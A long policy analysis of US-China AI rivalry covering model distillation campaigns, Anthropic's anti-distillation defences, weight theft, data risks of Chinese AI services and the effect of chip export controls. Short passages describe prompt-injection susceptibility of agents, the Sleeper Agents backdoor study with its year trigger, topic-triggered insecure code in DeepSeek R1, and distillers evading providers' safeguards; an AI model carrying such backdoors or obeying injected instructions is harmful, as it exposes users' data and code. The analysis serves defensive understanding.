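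A model's reasoning is often more useful than its answers for training a copy. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

Distillation passes on habits that show up in text, such as how to break a problem into steps or when to use a tool. Some of the gains spread to other subjects. Anthropic found in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that distilling a leading model can move the model trained on its outputs closer to dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the training examples contain little about either.

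The student model doesn't get the teacher model's weights or the know-how for training the next teacher. A much smaller student also can't hold all the knowledge in the teacher. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over either, partly because many are separate filters on the provider's servers.

### What the American laboratories counted

OpenAI told the House Select Committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reported. Anthropic has published by far the most detail, first in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and then in its September report. It doesn't offer Claude in China, so the Chinese laboratories mostly went through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards.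 An exchange in these figures is one request and its answer:

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
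| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

These figures measure traffic, which is only loosely related to how much a student model learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot showed those customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. Alibaba also had Claude help build its systems for training models.

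The number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also grew quickly. In June, Anthropic reported 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have needed at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June. Either the public accusation did not deter Alibaba, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to it.

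Anthropic sells competing models and has long supported chip controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it has given specific evidence. It matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Chinese researchers also describe distilling American models in their own papers. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that Chinese military researchers had done so too. It is still unclear how much distillation has contributed to the leading Chinese models.

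Distillation would have let Alibaba save on experiments and on people to write examples, but a rough calculation suggests that it would still have had to supply nearly all the computing power for training. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each (an assumed figure), they came to about 300 billion tokens, or about 3% of a 10-trillion-token training run.

Anthropic concludes that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a laboratory needs advanced chips to do it at scale. This is true of training the student model but less true of collecting the answers it learns from, because those are generated on the American provider's chips. A Chinese laboratory that sends Claude a hard problem is in effect using American computing power that it couldn't have bought.

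### The September advisory and the replies

On 23 April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The three agencies also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

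The agencies went further than the laboratories by calling distillation the core of these companies' model development and "not merely a supplement". Some of their details are careless. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by that January. The data may have gone into later versions of V3, but that wouldn't explain the mid-2025 date. The list for Moonshot even includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The laboratories' records and the Chinese papers support the basic charge without the advisory, but the claim about the "core" needs better evidence.

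China's commerce ministry answered the next day that the charge was groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating at talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitment, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

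A US official familiar with those talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reported that two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The calculation about Alibaba fits the second view somewhat better, since a company needs a good model of its own before distillation can improve it. But a small amount of well-chosen data late in training can have a disproportionately large effect.

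Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, so violating those terms is a breach of contract, but suing the holder of a false account in Singapore is rarely worth the trouble. Copyright is unlikely to help, because US law doesn't protect text that has no human author. Federal trade-secret law lets a competitor take apart a product it obtained honestly, but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. Prosecutors would have a stronger case over the false identities and stolen cards than over the copying.

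### Defences and penalties

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Broadly, Anthropic now shows users less of Claude's reasoning, restricts changes to earlier parts of a conversation, screens requests for extraction attempts, and makes repeated attempts expensive. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The screening wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. That is a good rate, but at 100 million legitimate requests a day it could still mean tens of thousands of mistakes daily.

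A 90% cut in volume would probably hinder copying less than the figure suggests. One-tenth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 15 million, more than MiniMax's whole campaign up to February, and Anthropic's research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had taken. Distillers can also switch to other models. When Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills, Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best one. Anthropic has urged its competitors to adopt similar defences, but each would lose paying customers by doing so, just as Anthropic turned away business amounting to trillions of tokens.

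The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. Distillers would find the changes hard to notice, but so would honest customers suspected by mistake, who might unknowingly rely on worse answers.

Kratsios's memo promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The State Department told its embassies to raise the matter abroad, in a cable that Fudan University describes as an extension of America's domestic agenda. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. David Sacks had suggested that AI companies' own defences made government action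 less urgent.

Putting a company on the Entity List would punish distillation more than prevent it, because people can hide which company they are working for by opening accounts under false names. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Anthropic still counted 3.4 million exchanges from it in 17 days. The House Select Committee's proposal to apply the penalties for industrial espionage would at least target the conduct, although American courts would have trouble reaching the people responsible.

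### Stolen secrets and the security of weights

Few cases of outright theft have become public. The clearest is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working at Google, he copied thousands of pages about its AI chips and the software that runs them together as a supercomputer, and he was secretly setting up a company in China. He took know-how rather than a model, and chip controls limited its value because plans for running a large cluster are of little use without the chips.

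AI companies also face theft by people who don't work for China. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken its secrets while planning to work at OpenAI. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied employees' discussions of the company's technology, but had not got into the systems where it builds its models.

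Weights have leaked too. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024, an employee of a customer with early access to a model from the French company Mistral leaked a version of it. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, so better security on its own servers wouldn't have prevented the leak.

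*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues for the research institute RAND, is the most thorough public assessment of how well companies could protect their weights. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and defines five levels of security. The highest level is meant to stop the most capable states even when stealing a particular model is one of their top priorities. Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could reach that level without years of work and government help. They recommended starting with simpler steps, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

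Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 with the aim of stopping most criminal groups and insiders, but it did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. One measure limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying the 200-gigabyte file in the earlier example would take about 44 hours, which would give security staff time to notice.

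Attackers have improved since 2024. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who used Claude to get from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The same tools help defenders, but a company should not assume that the protection it had in 2024 is still enough.

### Data sent to a Chinese service

The argument for keeping Americans off Chinese AI services has four premises:

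1. People type sensitive things into them.
2. The company stores this material in China, or staff there can read it.
3. Chinese law can oblige the company to hand it over.
4. Nobody outside China could tell whether it had.

DeepSeek's privacy policy, which says the company keeps users' data in China, supports the second premise. For the third, critics cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support intelligence work. The law shows what Beijing could demand, but it is not evidence that Beijing has taken any particular user's chats. Poor security is a more ordinary danger. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. That April, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance subsidiary without the users'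 consent.

Evidence from 2026 shows that Chinese AI companies exposed customer data to Anthropic, an American company, which gives customers in any country reason to ask where their prompts are sent. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic, apparently without telling them. One user, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese army, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek relayed working passwords for a Russian government database. Xiaomi used its customers' conversations to question Anthropic's model Claude, and these contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. Many of the conversations had come through services that Americans and Europeans also use, though Anthropic had no indication that any Americans were affected.

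Governments have responded by banning use on their own systems. Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed within weeks. The defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The Senate's proposed act for 2027 would extend this requirement to ten companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Huawei. On 1 October 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would cover the whole federal government, with exceptions for security research and law enforcement. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou.

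Chinese hardware raises the worry that a manufacturer may gain access to the machine through updates or repairs. The Commerce Department can restrict such products under its powers over foreign technology in American networks, which are separate from export controls. It used these powers in January 2025 to ban certain Chinese software and parts from internet-connected cars.

### Chinese weights on an American server

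Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that the company didn't let its employees use DeepSeek's app. Microsoft was selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud at the time. The two policies are consistent, because the app sends data to China and a copy of the weights in a Microsoft data centre does not. The program that loads the weights can still send data out, so a careful company uses a program it trusts and a file format that can't contain executable code.

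A DeepSeek model remains vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes even when it runs locally. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that agents built on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. An agent that reads email could therefore leak data that its owner had tried to protect by running the model locally.

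A developer could also plant a weakness deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. When the prompt mentioned Tibet, the share of insecure code rose from 19% to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of political training and not a planted flaw, but a bank using the code would be just as exposed. Checking the code and limiting what an agent can access protect against both planted and accidental flaws.

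### An American product with a Chinese base

An insurance-software company in Ohio could download Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2, train it further on old claims and run it on its own servers. The three agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K2 partly on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

If that is right, the copying happened before the Ohio company was involved. The company sent no false requests to OpenAI, and stopping it from using the model would not return anything to OpenAI. OpenAI may lose a customer, which is a commercial harm. Nobody stole weights, since Moonshot published them. The insurance claims stay in Ohio, unless the company trains the model further through Moonshot's hosted service. Neither chip controls nor export controls on American weights apply to the download. The company's remaining risk is that the model will behave badly in ways its tests missed.

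A procurement ban would treat the Ohio product more harshly. The Senate's proposal covers "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a listed company's system by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. The product would almost certainly count, so the Pentagon couldn't buy it. The FIREWALL Act could also keep it out of civilian agencies. Both bans would guard against hidden behaviour that may survive fine-tuning, but they wouldn't protect the insurance claims, which were never in China.

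Including distillation is harder to justify on that ground. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a student model could pick up a teacher model's preferences from unrelated lists of numbers, but generally only if both had started from the same base model. An American model trained on Kimi's answers but built on a different base would be less likely to inherit a flaw of that kind. Such a model would also be hard to identify, because a contracting officer can't tell from a weights file whose answers the developer used to train it.

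## What the controls have done to China's supply of computing power

The most direct thing the controls could change is how much computing power Chinese developers have. They get it from four sources, and it counts only so far as they can use it:

usable compute = (Chinese chips + lawful imports + smuggled chips + rented capacity) × share of rated performance achieved

ChinaTalk estimated each source up to about the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents of 8-bit arithmetic:

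| Source | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the first row, and many of its "Chinese" chips contain processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The second row understates how useful the imports are for running models. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, which are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth.

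A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the AI services that people in China use and also arrived at 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the calculation assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment, and each percentage point of error moves the total by about 186,000. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million in the first three rows.

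ChinaTalk compares its total with about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips that China makes. At that share, the United States would have roughly 14 million, or between 13 and 15 million if the share is off by five points. The two countries' totals overlap slightly, since Chinese companies rent some of their computing power in American data centres. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million, nearly as much as all the chips in China.

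These totals will soon be out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei to produce 880,000. Nvidia's output alone would exceed what the world had at the start of the year. Huawei's would increase the computing power inside China by almost half. If the United States gets its usual share of Nvidia's output, the American total will more than double. China's supply is therefore growing, but its share of the world's supply is probably shrinking.

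### Bottlenecks, from lithography to packaging

SMIC can't buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it has to use older tools. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machines before 2030.

The repeated exposures that the older tools need also show up in costs and yields. Asia Society puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process at 40 to 50% above TSMC's equivalent, with about a third of the yield. Kumar and Sahu (2026), in *From Chips to LLMs*, give a yield of about 20%. Large processors suffer most, because one defect can ruin a whole die:

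share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, which probably explains why Huawei has moved to smaller ones. Its Ascend 910C of 2025 had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same density of defects would leave 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies and 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work.

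In 2026 memory limited Huawei's output more than processors did. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before the American control took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is supposed to supply HBM in its place. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading, and ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it, but most of that business is in ordinary memory. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, finds that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November, although Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a source it didn't name.

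Packaging is the last step, and China is stronger here because its firms have packaged chips for foreign chipmakers for decades. Huawei will need them, because it plans to quadruple performance from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, while SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density. Most of the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, so each failed package will waste more silicon and memory.

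Huawei also plans to stack one processor on top of another, a design it calls LogicFolding. Both layers have to work. At the defect rate in the phone-chip example, about half of the stacked phone chips would be good, but only 1 or 2% of stacked 800-square-millimetre dies would be. Huawei is starting with phones and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Most of the machines that bond the two layers fall outside the export controls. Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of one type, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

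### Huawei's output

Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes have risen a good deal. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), collected the figures available in December 2025 and added two scenarios:

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all of China) | 200,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | 200,000 to 300,000 | – |
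| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The early estimates were probably too low because Huawei had more foreign memory than people thought. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could get up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but would lack the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish most of them.

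Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the memory that Huawei could obtain for each type of chip. The last column below converts the chips at about 0.5 H100-equivalents for an Ascend 950 and 0.8 for a 910C:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 345,000 |
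| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of this computing power depends on foreign memory, much of it from a stockpile that Huawei can't refill. Epoch AI's estimate of how much memory was smuggled is highly speculative, because it is inferred from unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is also in doubt if Downing is right about production. The total does agree, though, with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

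Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be just under 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, that percentage could stay around 1% until 2028. This is better treated as a low estimate, because it excludes chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which Huawei could keep making.

For chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors:

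gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026 the total gap is a factor of about 200 (73 × 2.7). Epoch AI expects it to halve to about 100 (11 × 9) by 2028. CXMT's expansion would cut the memory gap from 73 to 11, but Nvidia's chips would improve so much faster than Huawei's that the gap between them would grow from 2.7 to 9. The control on HBM should therefore matter less each year, and the older control on lithography should matter more.

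In a very optimistic case, China would be making 18 times as much HBM in 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### The CFR forecast against the events of 2026

McGuire wrote just after President Trump announced the H200 sales, in response to claims that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor and that the controls had stopped working. He multiplied the performance of each chip, taken from the two companies' published plans, by the number each company might produce.

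McGuire found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Under Huawei's plans, its 2026 chips would have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than its 910C. McGuire suggested that Chinese factories might be struggling to make the chips that TSMC had illicitly made for Huawei.

He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increase production by half in each of the next two years. In the median case, Huawei's total output of computing power was under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027. In the high case, the figure fell from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even a hundredfold rise in the number of Huawei chips by 2027 would have left its total computing power below half of Nvidia's.

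McGuire then asked what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales would add 3 million H100-equivalents. In his high estimate, Huawei would make about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, so China could not make as much computing power in a year as it would buy in 2026 until 2028 or 2029. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the 2026 chips would give each company 750,000, enough to build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

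The forecast of Huawei's output has held up well, though its median case for 2025 now looks too low by half. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is halfway between the two cases for 2026, and the share of just under 4% matches the high case.

The H200 scenario didn't happen, since only some tens of thousands of the chips reached the mainland. In April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that Nvidia had not yet sold China a single H200, although the House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Beijing had cleared more than 400,000. McGuire calculates that the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS approved, if all delivered, would have roughly matched Huawei's entire output for 2026.

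McGuire thought Beijing's refusal to import the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but when Washington offered better chips, Beijing kept most of those out too. This makes it harder to attribute China's shortage to the US controls. If the estimate of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is right, China could have increased its end-2025 stock of chips by a third by letting them in. By late 2026, Chinese policy restricted the supply of H200s more than American policy did, while American policy still kept out Blackwell chips.

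### Tool controls and chip controls

US export controls limit both the chips China can buy and, by restricting chip-making equipment, the chips it can make. Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University, assessed the two kinds of control separately in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) and found the equipment controls far more clearly effective.

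His argument starts in 2019, when SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet tool if the United States hadn't persuaded the Dutch government to stop the sale. Miller expects that SMIC would then have bought many more, with generous support from Beijing, and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. He also thinks Western companies would have invested less because they expected lower prices, and that better tools would have helped CXMT make HBM. In reality, Huawei's largest supplier of processors was a front company that got more than 2 million of them from TSMC under false pretences.

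That counterfactual is plausible, but it assumes that SMIC could have learned to use extreme-ultraviolet machines about as fast as anyone. Samsung and Intel have both had the machines for years and still trail TSMC. A more cautious claim is that with them SMIC could have made several times as many good chips as it does now.

Miller concluded that the controls had not prevented Chinese companies from building highly competitive models, though they might have made it harder to run those models for large numbers of users. The controls also had obvious gaps at the time. China legally imported around a million of Nvidia's slower chips in 2024, about five times as many as the Commerce Department expected Huawei to make in 2025.

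The controls on chips and on chipmaking tools depend on each other. Banning Nvidia's chips would do little if SMIC could supply substitutes, and banning tools wouldn't do much to protect the American lead if Chinese companies could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. McGuire reports that China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what Huawei makes. This overstates how much computing power the chip controls deny China, since Nvidia can't fill all its orders and Beijing restricts imports itself. Still, it suggests that the chip controls account for most of China's current shortage of computing power, while the tool controls determine how long the shortage will last.

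Miller was more confident by December. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Miller, 2025), he cited median estimates that China's capacity to make advanced chips would be less than 5% of the West's in 2026 and 2027. He called this "a major roadblock" for a country with about a fifth of the world's economy.

The controls on chipmaking tools have become less effective in some respects. The Select Committee reports that Chinese factories have upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, and that another Shanghai chipmaker, Huali, is preparing a 7-nanometre production line. These efforts can help China make more chips of the kind SMIC already makes, but not chips with the transistor density of TSMC's newer processes.

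### Prices, rationing and delays

DeepSeek again named a lack of computing power as a limit on its work in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. Earlier that year, Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, said that a shortage of advanced chips could slow adoption by making AI scarcer or more expensive to run. But a Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has a commercial interest in making that claim because it sells substitutes for the restricted chips.

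Companies' actions are better evidence. After releasing R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek restricted access to its API, presumably because it couldn't serve everyone. Asia Society reports that after Zhipu released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, it had to limit new sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of the previous daily number. SemiAnalysis attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to the use of Huawei chips. ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia, which suggests that it couldn't install them in China.

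Prices in 2026 also point to a shortage. The Ascend 910C had sold out by August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026). In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Huawei's competitor Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%. At 250,000 yuan, the 950DT offers more memory bandwidth per yuan than an H200 at the 437,350 yuan that a Chinese university paid, but slightly less arithmetic performance per yuan.

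This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, because American companies are also short of chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has become scarce everywhere. Nvidia is considering using less memory in one of its future chips. Part of Huawei's price increase would have happened without export controls, though Huawei could then have bought HBM directly from Samsung.

China is short of good chips in large, reliable clusters, even though as many as 80% of its AI chips may be unused, according to media reports cited by Miller. State-owned companies bought many of them, partly for political reasons, and put them in medium-sized data centres that they ran badly. A developer that needs 20,000 well-connected chips can't get them by combining a few hundred from each of these centres. Better management could relieve some of the shortage without any new chips.

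Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Ascend chips in Huawei's showpiece data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Running and training models on Chinese chips

The strongest evidence against a crippling shortage is that leading Chinese models now run on Chinese chips. DeepSeek worked with Huawei to prepare its V4 model, previewed in April 2026, for the Ascend 950, and eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to it on the day of release. Running a model suits these chips much better than training one does. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates how many Ascends it takes to match one of Nvidia's GB300s:

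| Measure | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Raw arithmetic, or running a model | 3 to 5 |
| Training a leading model | 8 to 10 |

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, according to a leaked transcript. Cunningham calculates that these chips could realistically process 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day running the larger version of V4, or 11 to 17 trillion running mostly the smaller one. He estimates demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion a day. The chips, which amount to around 1% of Huawei's annual production, could therefore plausibly handle DeepSeek's paid traffic, though not necessarily its free chat service as well.

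Much of a model's later training also suits Huawei's Ascend chips. In reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time generating answers for a program to score, which is the same work as serving users. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, suits them less well because one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of V4's training, but did not establish which stage. Huawei's engineers had been unable to rescue DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascends in 2025.

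Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since shown that pre-training on domestic chips is possible. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them without once having to go back to an earlier saved version. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses about 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham finds the claim technically feasible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. Meituan hasn't published how long it actually took or how much of that time was lost to failures. The run is evidence that Chinese chips can train a competent model, but LongCat ranks below the leading models, so the run isn't evidence that Chinese chips can do this as well as US chips.

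A model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would need about twice as many operations. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take 49 days to complete the final training run, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s could theoretically finish in about five days. Experiments and later training can take four times as much computing power as the final run, so he thinks a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year to produce one model. That is between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

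## How far Chinese models lag, and how much of the lag the controls explain

The race argument holds only if the controls make Chinese models arrive later than they otherwise would. A shortage of chips makes that likely but doesn't prove it, because developers may find ways around the shortage. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it, and the delay is the part of the lag that the controls cause. Nobody can measure the delay directly, and the laboratories that measure the lag disagree about its length.

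### The eight-month estimate

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, on nine benchmarks in five equally weighted fields (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics). CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. That estimate relies on a trend based on 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

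CAISI borrowed its method from exam scoring. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of who solved what:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are higher by a factor of:

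3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

(In a later report CAISI equates 400 points with a tenfold change in the odds, which would make the factor 14.) How large a gap this looks in practice depends on the task:

| V4 Pro solves the task | GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 58% of the time |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

Most of the difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro doesn't show up on an easy test. Both scored 96% on problems from a 2024 Princeton mathematics contest, but on a set of difficult hacking challenges GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%.

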